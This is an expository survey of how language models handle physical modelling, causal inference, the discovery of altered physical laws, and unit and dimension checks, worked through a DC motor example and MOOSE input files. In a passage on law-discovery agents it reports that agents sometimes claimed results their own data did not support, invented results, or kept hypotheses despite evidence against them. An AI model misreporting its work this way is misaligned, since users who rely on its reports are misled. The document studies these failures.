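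The researchers asked four language models each question several times and counted only the worst answer, because engineers need answers they can rely on. A wrong answer scored 0, one worthy of a junior engineer scored 0.5, and one worthy of a senior engineer scored 1. The table gives average scores for some categories.

| Task | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | LLaMA 3.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
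| Detecting causes in a description | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Building and using a physical model | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inferring the chain of events behind a fault | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dependencies among several variables | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Effects between indirectly connected modules | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting causes in a text but the worst at physical modelling. A language model can repeat a description's statement that a blocked valve raises the pressure, but a physical model also needs the equation, the parameter values and the links to everything else the pressure affects. Heesch and colleagues report that in physical modelling the language models mostly either hallucinated or failed to produce physically meaningful relationships.

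The questions about several variables asked, for example, how a system responds when one setting changes and the others must stay within their limits. The scores were low, but there were only four such questions, so half a point on one question moves the average by 0.125, and the gap between 0.38 and 0.63 is two half-points. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on the related task of tracing effects between distant modules, so its 0.38 may be partly due to the particular questions. Counting the worst answer also lowers every score. A language model that is right 90% of the time gives five correct answers in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

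Heesch and colleagues also gave the language models 30 steps of a time series and asked for the next ten. One set of series came from a simulation of three connected water tanks, the other from hourly records of a power transformer. In some runs they supplied a wrong description of the system, which made little difference. Qwen2.5's mean squared error on the tanks was 0.0116 with both the short correct description and the wrong one. On the power transformer, no language model's error changed by more than 8%.

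In an apparent exception, the wrong description raised LLaMA 3.3's error on the tanks from 0.032 to 0.060. A longer, correct description with the tanks' equations raised it further, to 0.079, so the length of the text, rather than the false physics, may have caused the increase. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved when given the equations, and their errors remained far above Qwen2.5's. The tanks fill and empty in cycles, and one can continue a cycle without knowing what it represents.

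Heesch and colleagues conclude that a language model should write a simulation instead of forecasting numbers itself. That is sensible advice, but the scores they report for physical modelling mean somebody has to check the simulation.

All four language models are now out of date. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with newer models on a different task, identifying direct causal links in a medical network of eight yes-or-no variables such as smoking, lung disease and breathlessness. For each pair of variables, they asked the models how likely a direct causal link was, and then how likely it was that there was none. They counted contradictory or noncommittal answers as "uncertain". GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly even when uncertain answers were penalized, while GPT-4o's score dropped by about 0.29 at the full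 penalty.

Most of the language models included too many links. Several added a direct link from smoking to breathlessness, although in this network smoking affects breathlessness only through the diseases. The same mistake in the motor model would be an extra term for torque produced directly by the voltage, which would count the voltage's influence twice because it already acts through the current. GPT-5.2 avoided such errors, but it may have memorized the network, which is a well-known textbook example. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 when it was given only the variables' names and 0.84 when the descriptions hinted at the causal structure.

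### Physical law or familiar pattern

Testing whether a system has learned a law or only a pattern requires a task on which the two give different answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built such a task from planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planet positions. It was not a language model, because it was trained on no text. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

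They then trained the model further to give the gravitational force on each planet, and had a program search for the formula that best matched the model's answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to each mass and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The program was able to find Newton's law, because it did so all five times when it searched the answers of a simple comparison method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

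The transformer could forecast an orbit from its shape, as Johannes Kepler did before anyone had a law of gravitation. An accurate predicted orbit is therefore weak evidence that the model has the forces right. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) quotes Vafa as saying that the team asked whether such systems had moved from predictions to laws "so far". The team left open whether they could.

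Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not explain what they were. Most of the answers were poor, even though the task is solvable. In the published example, each given force times the squared distance from the sun is about 0.0212, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance gives the missing values. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer language models might well find this relationship.

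Altered laws make it harder for a language model to succeed by recalling known formulas. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) turns 12 known laws into 108 false ones, for example by changing a square to a cube, and changes the units of a constant in each law so that the dimensions still match. The language model chooses the experiments. For gravitation, it sets two masses and a distance and receives the force. It can repeat this up to a limit before submitting a formula. In the harder versions, the law is one part of a larger system, and the language model has to infer it from the system's output. A formula counts as correct if its structure is right, whatever the values of its constants, so the scores do not measure parameter errors.

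In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues ran the same tasks a year later with three lighter language models. They compared an ordinary agent with one that records every hypothesis, tests each against all the measurements so far, and must review the whole record before submitting its answer.

| Language model | Slightly altered law, alone | Heavily altered law in a complex system | All tasks |
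|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20.1% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 92.4% | 29.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (2026) | 86.1% | 3.7% | 46.6% |
| the same, with the record | 92.6% | 11.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash (2026) | 78.7% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| the same, with the record | 90.7% | 17.6% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (2026) | 94.4% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| the same, with the record | 94.4% | 16.7% | 72.1% |

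GPT-5 could not have reached 72.9% by reciting memorized laws, because no textbook contains these ones. But its score falls by two thirds from the easiest tasks to the hardest, and real devices are more like the hard tasks. When Zheng and colleagues added random errors at a level of just 0.0001, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini fell by 13 to 15%. Letting the language models run code helped the weak ones (GPT-4.1 rose from 5.3% to 16.1%) and slightly hurt the strong ones (GPT-5 fell from 72.9% to 69.6%). Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models use code to fit a passable formula and then stop looking for a better one.

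Yu and colleagues also examined what went wrong in 243 runs with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of them, the ordinary agent made claims that its own data did not support, for instance by misreading or inventing a result. In another 15.7%, it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. The record reduced these shares to 19.8% and 9.5%. Because an agent may run the right experiment and still report a conclusion that the data do not support, users should compare its conclusions with the raw measurements. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested agents on 118 problems from current research and found that they did not consistently pick the best of the laws they had proposed.

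In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) varied how much prior knowledge a language model had about interactive physics problems and found that this knowledge mattered most on the difficult ones. The result is more reassuring for a standard motor, which a model's training data probably covers well, than for an unusual device.

### Good predictions with the wrong explanation

Unlike NewtonBench, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) does not give the language model the relevant quantities. It contains 22 simulated worlds with strange physics, such as invisible particles or a force that reverses periodically. The language model places test particles, watches them move, and then submits both a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. A submission passes if the program's error is below 10% of the variance of the motion and the explanation scores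 at least 0.9 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36.4% within five attempts. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues think that it settled on a law early and then refined the parameters. In engineering, too, fitting more parameters to a wrong equation makes its curve match the data better, which can hide the error.

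The researchers also replaced the experiments chosen by the language models with random ones. Both leading models did worse, so their choice of experiments had helped. In one failed run, the model had measured at too few moments for its data to show that the force changed over time.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models discover altered physical laws without being given a task. The researchers' system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls, boxes and parts for building instruments. In 14 of 15 scenes, one law differs from ordinary physics. GPT-6-Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and eleven other language models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

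To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law with all its conditions and support it with recorded experiments. GPT-6-Astra usually supported its claims with evidence but often stated only part of the law. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence. Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged the reports, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

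In one scene, a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided. Either the balls had exchanged colours or each had flipped to the other colour, and more collisions between red and blue balls could not show which. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, since an exchange would leave both red and a flip would turn both blue. They stayed red, which ruled out a flip.

DeepSeek-Flash did worse in the control scene, where the physics was ordinary. A ball travelled further on a grey tile, and the model concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. The judge rejected 36.1% of all reports on this scene because they announced a false anomaly or explained ordinary physics without enough evidence. A language model that infers a friction coefficient from such evidence has hallucinated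 it, even though it ran an experiment.

### Inferring causes and repeating them

Some researchers argue that such failures are unavoidable. A paper from 2023 called language models "causal parrots", which, as Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, summarise it, recite causal facts from their training text instead of inferring them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, give the most explicit argument. It runs roughly as follows:

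1. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it.
2. A causal model predicts each quantity from its direct causes alone. If rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully, then once we know that the ground is wet, the rain tells us nothing more about how people walk. A language model still takes the word "rain" into account.
3. Its causal judgements therefore depend on word order, on the distance between words and on irrelevant details in the text.
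4. Measurements do not repair this, because a language model reads numbers as pieces of text and has no built-in way to calculate with them.
5. So a language model should not decide whether a causal link exists or which way it points. It may only suggest where a statistical algorithm should search first.

The argument shows that training on word prediction does not guarantee a causal model, but not that none can form. As Wu and colleagues themselves note, the word-by-word formula holds for any text, so it does not prevent a language model from learning to ignore the rain once the ground is wet. Claude learned a way to add numbers from the same kind of training. Tests are needed to establish whether a language model has learned a particular causal structure, and GPT-6-Astra's experiment with the red balls is hard to describe as recitation.

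The premise about numbers is also weaker now, because agents can write a program that calculates correlations. But even correctly calculated correlations do not show which quantity causes the other. For the base motor without a load, the voltage is always 0.052 times the speed. A generator with a constant of 0.052 V s/rad, turned by an engine and connected to nothing, gives the same relation. Neither a language model nor a statistician could tell from a table of voltages and speeds which machine produced it. Switching off the power supply would identify the machine, because the motor would stop but the engine would keep turning the generator.

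For many engineering tasks, a language model only needs to repeat the textbook account correctly. If it does this for a DC motor, it has given the right causal structure. Whether the model can also reason about cause and effect matters more when the device differs from the textbook version, or when the supply holds the current constant, whereas most examples fix the voltage.

Roy and Parbhoo try to prove that the failure is inherent in the usual training methods. Their theorem applies to neural networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Such a network must give similar scores to similar texts, and descriptions of two large causal networks may differ in only a few words. Real language models need not train this way, so the theorem may explain their errors but does not prove that they must fail. The paper's main example is also flawed. It contrasts a chain, in which A affects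 B and B affects C, with a fork, in which B affects both A and C. Both have the same pattern of correlations and independences, so observational data alone could not distinguish them, but the paper's definition requires structures that differ in this pattern.

Their remedy is more useful than the proof. The language model proposes several candidate causal structures, and an ordinary program takes over the decision:

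- For each candidate, the program works out which quantities would change if somebody set one of them from outside.
- It picks the question whose answer should best separate the candidates.
- The language model answers yes or no.
- The program multiplies the probability of each candidate by 0.9 if it agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it does not, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

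If two candidates are equally likely, one answer raises the probability of the favoured candidate to 90%, and a second, agreeing answer raises it to 98.8% (0.81 / 0.82). On a test that describes correlations in words and asks which causal claims follow, the procedure raised the score of the language model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100. On an extended test with up to 24 variables, it reached 83.2% accuracy. However, the correct verdict in the extended test is always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

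The language model predicts the results of the interventions that the procedure chooses, but nobody carries them out. If the model is wrong about a device, it may give the same wrong answer each time, which will raise the program's confidence in the wrong structure. Zou and Liu found that some errors persisted when they repeated and rephrased their questions about statistical effects. With a real device, measurements can replace the model's answers without changing the rest of the procedure.

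### Predict the response, then test it

For a single physical model, an engineer can run this check by hand. State what the supply holds fixed, choose a change, and write down which quantities should respond, in which direction and by how much. Then make the change and measure. The predictions have to come first, because it is easy to find an explanation for almost any result afterwards. For the base motor, which starts at 461.5 rad/s, 0.923 A and 24 V, the equations give these responses:

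| Change | Held fixed | Speed | Current | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm added in series | 24 V | −17.1 rad/s | −0.034 A | 0 |
| 1 ohm added in series | 0.923 A | 0 | 0 | +0.92 V |
| Load torque of 0.01 N m | 24 V | −3.8 rad/s | +0.19 A | 0 |
| Load torque of 0.01 N m | 0.923 A | −100 rad/s | 0 | −5.0 V |

If a quantity moves the wrong way, or moves when it should stay still, the likely causes are a missing term, a wrong sign or a wrong assumption about what the supply holds constant. If it moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount, the cause is more often a wrong parameter value. For example, if the true friction coefficient were 3e-4 instead of 1e-4, the extra resistor would slow the motor by 41.5 rad/s at 24 V instead of 17.1 rad/s.

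The predicted response also has to be larger than the measurement error. A tachometer accurate to 1% could miss the drop of 3.8 rad/s under load, but an ammeter would easily register the 21% rise in current. Before a motor is built, an engineer can make the same changes in the script and compare the results with predictions from the specification. This comparison finds places where the script departs from the specification, but not errors in the specification itself.

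Varying some quantities does little to test a physical model. Suppose a language model leaves out the back-EMF, and someone then sets the friction coefficient to 0.0026 N m s so that the simulated speed matches the measured 461.5 rad/s. This physical model predicts the correct steady speed at every voltage and under every load, because the extra friction slows the rotor exactly as much as the missing back-EMF would have. An engineer who varied only the voltage and the load, and measured only the speed, would not find the error. Adding the 1-ohm resistor exposes it, because the false physical model predicts that the speed will halve to 230.8 rad/s, while the real motor slows to 444.4 rad/s.

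It is therefore best to hold out at least one type of change when fitting the physical model. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) applies this principle to automated research by scoring the equations an agent finds on how well they predict the effects of interventions it has not yet seen.

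## What unit and dimension checks can find

Using dimensional analysis, a program can find some errors in a physical model before anyone simulates or measures anything, given only the kind of quantity each symbol stands for. An equation that sets a voltage equal to a current, or adds a length to a time, is wrong whatever its numbers are. The method is more than a century old and takes almost no computing time, but most of the wrong motor models in the earlier sections would pass this check.

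### The motor's voltage equation, step by step

The dimension of a quantity is its combination of base quantities, and we can write it as a list of exponents, or vector. The motor needs four base quantities: mass, length, time and current. One volt is 1 kg m² s⁻³ A⁻¹, so a voltage has the vector (1, 2, −3, −1). The rules are short:

- For a product, add the vectors. For a quotient, subtract them.
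- For a power, multiply the vector by the exponent. A square root halves every entry.
- For a sum or an equation, require the same vector in every term.
- Inside an exponential, a logarithm or a sine, require a pure number, whose vector is all zeros.

Applied to the voltage equation U = R i + L di/dt + k w, they give:

| Term | Vectors of its factors | Vector of the term |
|---|---|---|
| U | (1, 2, −3, −1) | (1, 2, −3, −1) |
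| R i | (1, 2, −3, −2) + (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 2, −3, −1) |
| L di/dt | (1, 2, −2, −2) + (0, 0, −1, 1) | (1, 2, −3, −1) |
| k w | (1, 2, −2, −1) + (0, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 2, −3, −1) |

All four terms have the same dimensions. If a language model omits the derivative and writes L i, that term has the vector (1, 2, −2, −1), and the program rejects the equation.

Scripts often omit a symbol's unit. If the unit of k is missing, the program treats the four exponents of k as unknowns. The voltage equation requires k + (0, 0, −1, 0) = (1, 2, −3, −1), so k must be (1, 2, −2, −1). The torque equation requires k + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 2, −2, 0), which gives the same answer.

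Suppose the language model has written k i instead of k w in the voltage equation. The faulty equation is dimensionally consistent on its own, because k could be a resistance. But k would then have a time exponent of −3, while the torque equation requires −2. k cannot have both, so at least one equation is wrong.

Each of these requirements is a linear equation in the unknown exponents, so a program can solve them together by row reduction, which eliminates the unknowns one by one. If a row ends up as 0 = 1, the physical model is inconsistent.

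Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, built this procedure into an equation-discovery system, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. The program first checks each operation separately, then solves the linear system for the whole formula. One of their examples shows why the second step is necessary. The result should be an area, and the inputs are two lengths and three pure numbers. The search proposes replacing the two lengths with their ratio. The first step accepts this because one length can be divided by another. But every input is now a pure number, so the formula cannot produce an area. The solver typically detects this in less than a millisecond, before the program spends time fitting the formula to data.

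### Units in software

In most programming languages, `k = 0.05` stores only a number, and the unit is written in a comment, if anywhere. Unit-aware software keeps track of the unit as well. Microsoft's language F# checks units when it compiles a program, so a script that adds volts to amperes never runs. It then discards the units, so the checks don't slow the program down when it runs. The Python library Pint attaches a unit to each value while the program runs. It converts between compatible units, so 1 metre plus 1 foot gives 1.3048 metres, but 1 metre plus 1 second stops with an error. In Modelica, a language for physical models, modellers can declare a unit for every variable, and simulation tools can check that the units in each equation match.

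A user can therefore add unit checks with little effort by asking the language model to write the motor script with Pint, a unit-aware library. The program will then stop at an omitted derivative instead of producing a curve. But Pint accepts whatever unit the script declares. If the language model attaches "V s/rad" to a number that the datasheet gives in another unit, the program will run despite the wrong label.

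### Dimension errors and scale errors

Writing L i for L di/dt is a dimension error, because L i is the wrong kind of quantity. In a scale error, the quantity is the right kind, but the number belongs to a different unit.

Motor datasheets often state the back-EMF constant in volts per 1000 revolutions per minute. For the base motor, the entry would be 5.24 V per 1000 rpm. A revolution is 2π radians and a minute is 60 seconds, so 1000 rpm is 104.7 rad/s, and

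k = 5.24 / 104.7 = 0.05 V s/rad.

If a language model copies 5.24 into the script as k, the simulated motor settles at 4.6 rad/s, less than one turn per second, and most users would notice. If it first divides by 1000 to get volts per rpm, k becomes 0.00524 and the motor settles at 987 rad/s. That is about twice the correct speed but believable for a small motor. The no-load current of almost 19 A is a better clue. Both wrong values of k have the same dimension as the correct one, so comparing exponent vectors cannot separate them. The software also needs the original unit of the number and the conversion factor for each unit.

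NASA lost a spacecraft to a scale error in September 1999. The Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters on its way to Mars, and software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. A pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor. NASA's investigation board concluded that the orbiter came within about 57 km of the surface instead of the planned 226 km. Engineers had considered 80 km the lowest altitude it could survive.

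Both units measure impulse, so dimensional analysis would have accepted the file. Unit-aware software would have helped only if the file had included units with its numbers. Comparing the file with the specification would have exposed the error, because the specification named the unit.

Input files for simulators also often contain numbers without units, so the simulator can't detect that a value is in the wrong unit. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, asked eight language models for input scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. One task was to shoot a projectile into niobium at 2 km/s. With the unit setting for metals, LAMMPS reads a speed as a bare number in ångströms per picosecond, so 2 km/s should be written as 20. The language models frequently wrote 2000, the value in metres per second,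 which would make the projectile a hundred times too fast.

In a follow-up test with an automatic checking tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplied the size of the simulated box by the spacing of the atoms one time too many. The box was 3.3 times too long in each direction, so its volume was about 36 times too large. The script passed every automated stage, and a human expert had to find the error. If the quantities had carried units, the extra multiplication would have produced an area where the script needed a length.

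### Unit errors by language models

Early chatbots could miss obvious dimension errors. In *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question that mixed poundals, a unit of force, with dynes per centimetre, a unit of force per length. ChatGPT converted one into the other, although no conversion exists.

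Derivations are a harder test, because a language model can follow the rules of algebra and still violate physics. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) studied this in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*. They expanded Wikipedia derivations into 218 short derivations with about one operation per step. The prompt gave the starting equations, or premises, and the result to derive. They then deleted one or two premises, so the language model had to recall the missing physics or find another route.

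When given all the premises, GPT-4 produced coherent derivations in 79% of the 179 cases that the researchers checked by hand. On derivations with at least three premises, its score for textual overlap with the reference solution fell from 79.7 to 73.8 when one premise was removed and to 58.9 when two were. Overlap is a poor measure of correctness, since one wrong derivation scored 71, but manual checks showed a similar decline. GPT-4 often worked backwards from the given result and invented steps to reach it.

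A dimension check would have caught one of the following two published errors but not the other. In a derivation of Snell's law, which describes how light bends between two materials, GPT-4 set the speed of light equal to the refractive index. The check finds this error because the refractive index is a pure number, not a speed. In a derivation of Gauss's law, GPT-4 started with a statement about the total charge in a volume and cancelled the integrals on both sides to get a statement about each point. This step is valid only if the field and the charge are spread evenly, but the check misses the error because every term has the right dimension. The researchers also report frequent errors with minus signs, which no dimension check finds.

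Later results suggest that unit errors are a small part of the problem. *CMPhysBench*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), contains 520 graduate-level calculation problems about solids and liquids. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers into eight classes. Errors of unit or dimension made up less than 2%, so a perfect unit checker would have corrected very few of these answers. The 2% may be somewhat too low, because the class for inconsistent notation also covers misused units. The largest class was misused concepts and physical models, with 66.5% of GPT-4o's own errors and 56.3% of DeepSeek-V3's. Mathematical or logical errors typically made up another 20 to 30%.

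We can infer little about current language models from the low scores on CMPhysBench, where the best model tested got 28% correct. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six other physics benchmarks. Of 308 supposed errors, only 19 were mistakes by the language model. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference solutions or faulty grading. On one of the six, which like CMPhysBench covers the theory of solids and liquids, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the corrections. Nobody has audited CMPhysBench in the same way, so some of its classified errors may not be errors either.

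Recent benchmarks seldom count unit errors separately. *PhysElite* (2026), a test with olympiad-level problems, groups unit-conversion errors with arithmetic and substitution mistakes.

The most direct recent test asked language models to assign the exponents themselves. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) did this in *AI Buckingham*, which describes a system for finding scaling laws. Three small language models read descriptions of ten physical problems, named the relevant quantities and gave each one its exponents. GPT-5 mini then compared the answers with a database of physical quantities and could request one revision. Each language model had 200 trials:

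| Language model | Correct at first | Correct after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

Besides unit errors, these rates include trials that failed because the language model named the wrong quantities or the reviewer made a mistake. In one of the ten problems, every exponent was right from the start, but six trials failed because of the reviewer's faulty corrections or citations.

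GPT-5 mini took the symbol η for a magnetic diffusivity when the problem meant electrical resistivity. GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time. Two of the language models got the dimensions of the integral of a squared speed over a distance wrong, for instance by leaving out the factor of length that the integration adds. If the same language model writes the equations and declares the units, such a mistake can make a correct equation fail the check or a wrong one pass. Taking the dimensional exponents from a table avoids this, as long as somebody has matched each symbol to the right entry.

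### Wrong physical models with correct dimensions

For the base motor, the correct steady speed is 461.5 rad/s. Each of the following errors leaves every dimension intact:

| Error | Why the dimensions still match | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Friction has the wrong sign, k i + b w | a sign has no dimension | 500 rad/s |
| The conversion from rpm omits 2π, so k = 0.314 | turns and radians are both pure numbers | 76 rad/s |
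| The script subtracts the rotor's kinetic energy, ½ J w², as if it were a load torque | a joule and a newton-metre have the same exponents | 131 rad/s |
| The script uses k²/R, which is 0.0025 N m s, as the friction coefficient | k²/R has the same dimension as b | 240 rad/s |

The wrong sign is the easiest error to miss, because the speed is only 8% too high. But it also makes the current negative, so the simulated motor feeds power back into its supply while driving the rotor.

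Torque and energy share a dimension because dimensional analysis treats an angle as a pure number. A torque of 1 N m does 1 joule of work for every radian the shaft turns. If software treated angle as a base quantity, torque would be energy per angle, and the two would have different dimensions. But then the usual formula for the speed of a point on the rotor's rim, radius times angular speed, would need an extra constant to cancel the angle.

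A language model could easily make the mistake in the last row when using a real datasheet. Some manufacturers list k²/R as a "damping constant", because back-EMF slows a motor much as friction does. This constant has the unit of a friction coefficient but is 25 times as large as b in the base motor. Dimension checks also miss different values for two constants that must be equal. A script with a back-EMF constant of 0.05 and a torque constant of 0.06 has consistent dimensions, although such a motor would create energy.

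Temperature poses a different problem, because Celsius and kelvin have different zero points. The density of a gas is its pressure times its molar mass, divided by the gas constant times the absolute temperature. At 25 °C the absolute temperature is 298.15 K, and air at normal pressure has a density of 1.18 kg/m³. If a language model puts 25 into the formula instead of 298.15, the result is 14.1 kg/m³, which is 11.9 times too large. A dimension check doesn't find the error, because 25 and 298.15 are both temperatures. By default, Pint raises an error if a value labelled as degrees Celsius is multiplied, but it accepts a 25 labelled as kelvin. Banning Celsius altogether would be too strict, since heat flow through a wall depends on a temperature difference, which is the same number in both units.

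In research problems, the missing factor can come from a convention. Ansari and colleagues repaired one question that asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic material without specifying which of two standard definitions of spin to use. The two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Both are legitimate and have the same dimensions, so a language model that picks one without saying so can be wrong by that factor without failing a dimension check.

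A theorem that Edgar Buckingham published in 1914 explains what all these cases have in common. It states that any dimensionally consistent law can be rewritten as a relation among pure numbers, and it gives the number of independent ones: the number of quantities minus the rank of their table of exponents, which is the number of independent rows. At steady speed, the motor has five quantities, U, R, k, b and w, and their table has rank 3. Two pure numbers remain, and we can choose k w / U and R b / k². The law must then have the form

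k w / U = f(R b / k²)

for some function f. The correct function is f(x) = 1 / (1 + x). In the base motor, x is 0.04, and 1 / 1.04 gives the speed of 461.5 rad/s. The wrong friction sign corresponds to f(x) = 1 / (1 − x), which gives 500 rad/s. Dimensional analysis has nothing to say about f, and signs, factors of 2π and whole missing terms can all be part of it. As Cheng and colleagues put it in their own terms, the classical method defines the admissible combinations but does not determine which ones matter. Their system has to find that out from data.

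### Constants that can carry any unit

So far, every constant had a unit fixed beforehand. Without that condition, the check can detect almost no errors. Austel, Cornelio and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization*, which describes an earlier equation-discovery system. Their example is the gravitational force between two masses at a distance r.

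If constants must be pure numbers, the force can only be a product of powers of the two masses and the distance, or a sum of such products. For one product with exponents a, b and c, the requirements are:

- mass: a + b = 1
- length: c = 1
- time: 0 = −2

The last line is impossible because the dimension of force includes time, and no combination of masses and distances does. The check correctly shows that something is missing, in this case the gravitational constant G.

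If the program can add constants with any unit, it can make any term in any formula dimensionally consistent. Newton's law, h₁ m₁ m₂ / r², is consistent if h₁ has the unit of G, but so is the nonsensical formula h₂ m₁ / m₂ + h₃ m₂ r if h₂ is in newtons and h₃ in s⁻². Dimensional analysis then "conveys essentially no information", as the researchers put it. They report that an earlier system, AI Feynman, avoided this problem by supplying known constants such as G with their values and units and allowing no other constants with units.

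A language model can introduce a free constant without intending to evade a check. When a term has the wrong units, the model may add a coefficient with a comment such as "empirical constant, V s²/rad²". The units then match only because the comment assigns the coefficient whatever units were missing.

Engineers have legitimate uses for such constants, so forbidding them would go too far. For example, the friction coefficient b has the unit N m s so that b w is a torque. If a language model makes friction grow with the square of the speed w, as air resistance on a fan does, then b w² is also a torque, with b in N m s². The check accepts either version if the script sets the unit of b to fit the equation, but it rejects the second if the unit comes from a datasheet that lists b in N m s.

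If a constant appears in several equations, a unit check can still find some errors even when nobody knows the constant's unit. The torque equation exposed the faulty k i in the voltage equation this way. The friction coefficient b appears only once, so a modeler can choose its unit and value to fit any formula. With b set to 2.17e-7 N m s², the quadratic version settles at exactly 461.5 rad/s at 24 V. At 12 V, the two versions predict 230.8 and 235.2 rad/s, a 2% difference that a tachometer accurate to 1% would only just detect.

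## Simulations that run but solve a different problem

A unit check cannot show whether friction in the base motor should grow with the speed w or with its square unless the unit of the friction coefficient b is fixed. A specification can settle this by listing the friction torque as b w, with b = 1e-4 N m s. Anyone who compares a script containing b w² with that specification can then see the mismatch without running the script.

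A script is faithful to its specification if it contains every requested term, coefficient, coupling and condition, and nothing else. For the base motor, the specification lists four terms in the voltage equation, three in the torque equation, the parameter values, zero initial current and speed, and a constant 24 V supply. Comparing the script with this list would catch all four dimensionally consistent errors, as well as the inductance of 5 mH. The reversed friction sign and the two wrong coefficients differ from listed items, and the subtracted kinetic energy is not on the list.

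This comparison does not involve the motor itself, so a script can be faithful to the specification and still predict the wrong speed. This happens if the specification contains the friction coefficient of Stolp's motor and the script uses that value. A faithful script may also arrange the equations differently from the specification. For example, di/dt = (U − R i − k w) / L is the same voltage equation rearranged, so a program that checks fidelity has to recognise an equation in different forms.

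### How MOOSE builds an equation from a list

Song and colleagues automated the comparison for MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulating heat, flow, deformation and combinations of them. A MOOSE input file lists objects that each add one known term to the equation, rather than stating the equation in full.

One request in their benchmark, MooseBench, describes a substance that spreads through a square 1 m wide with a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s. The concentration c is zero at the left edge, 1 mol/(m² s) enters at the right edge, and the top and bottom are insulated. The square starts empty, and the simulation covers two seconds. The equation is

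dc/dt = D (d²c/dx² + d²c/dy²), with D = 0.1 m²/s.

MOOSE solves such equations with the finite element method. It multiplies every term by a test function ψ, integrates over the square, and finds the concentration for which the integrals add up to zero whatever test function is used:

∫ ψ (dc/dt) dA + ∫ D ∇ψ · ∇c dA − ∫ ψ q ds = 0

Here ∇ stands for the slope of a quantity in each direction, and q is the inflow through the right edge. Each integral comes from one object in the file:

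| Part of the request | Object in the input file |
|---|---|
| The concentration changes over time | `TimeDerivative`, a kernel (an object that adds a term inside the region) |
| Diffusion with D = 0.1 | `CoefDiffusion`, a kernel with the coefficient 0.1 |
| 1 mol/(m² s) enters at the right | `NeumannBC`, a boundary condition with the value 1 |
| Zero concentration at the left | `DirichletBC`, a boundary condition with the value 0 |
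| Insulated top and bottom, empty at the start | none needed |

MOOSE also has a kernel called `Diffusion`, which takes no coefficient, so D is effectively 1. If a language model uses this kernel, the file runs normally, but after two seconds the concentration at the right edge is 0.99 mol/m³ instead of the correct 5.04. Both values are plausible for a substance spreading through a square.

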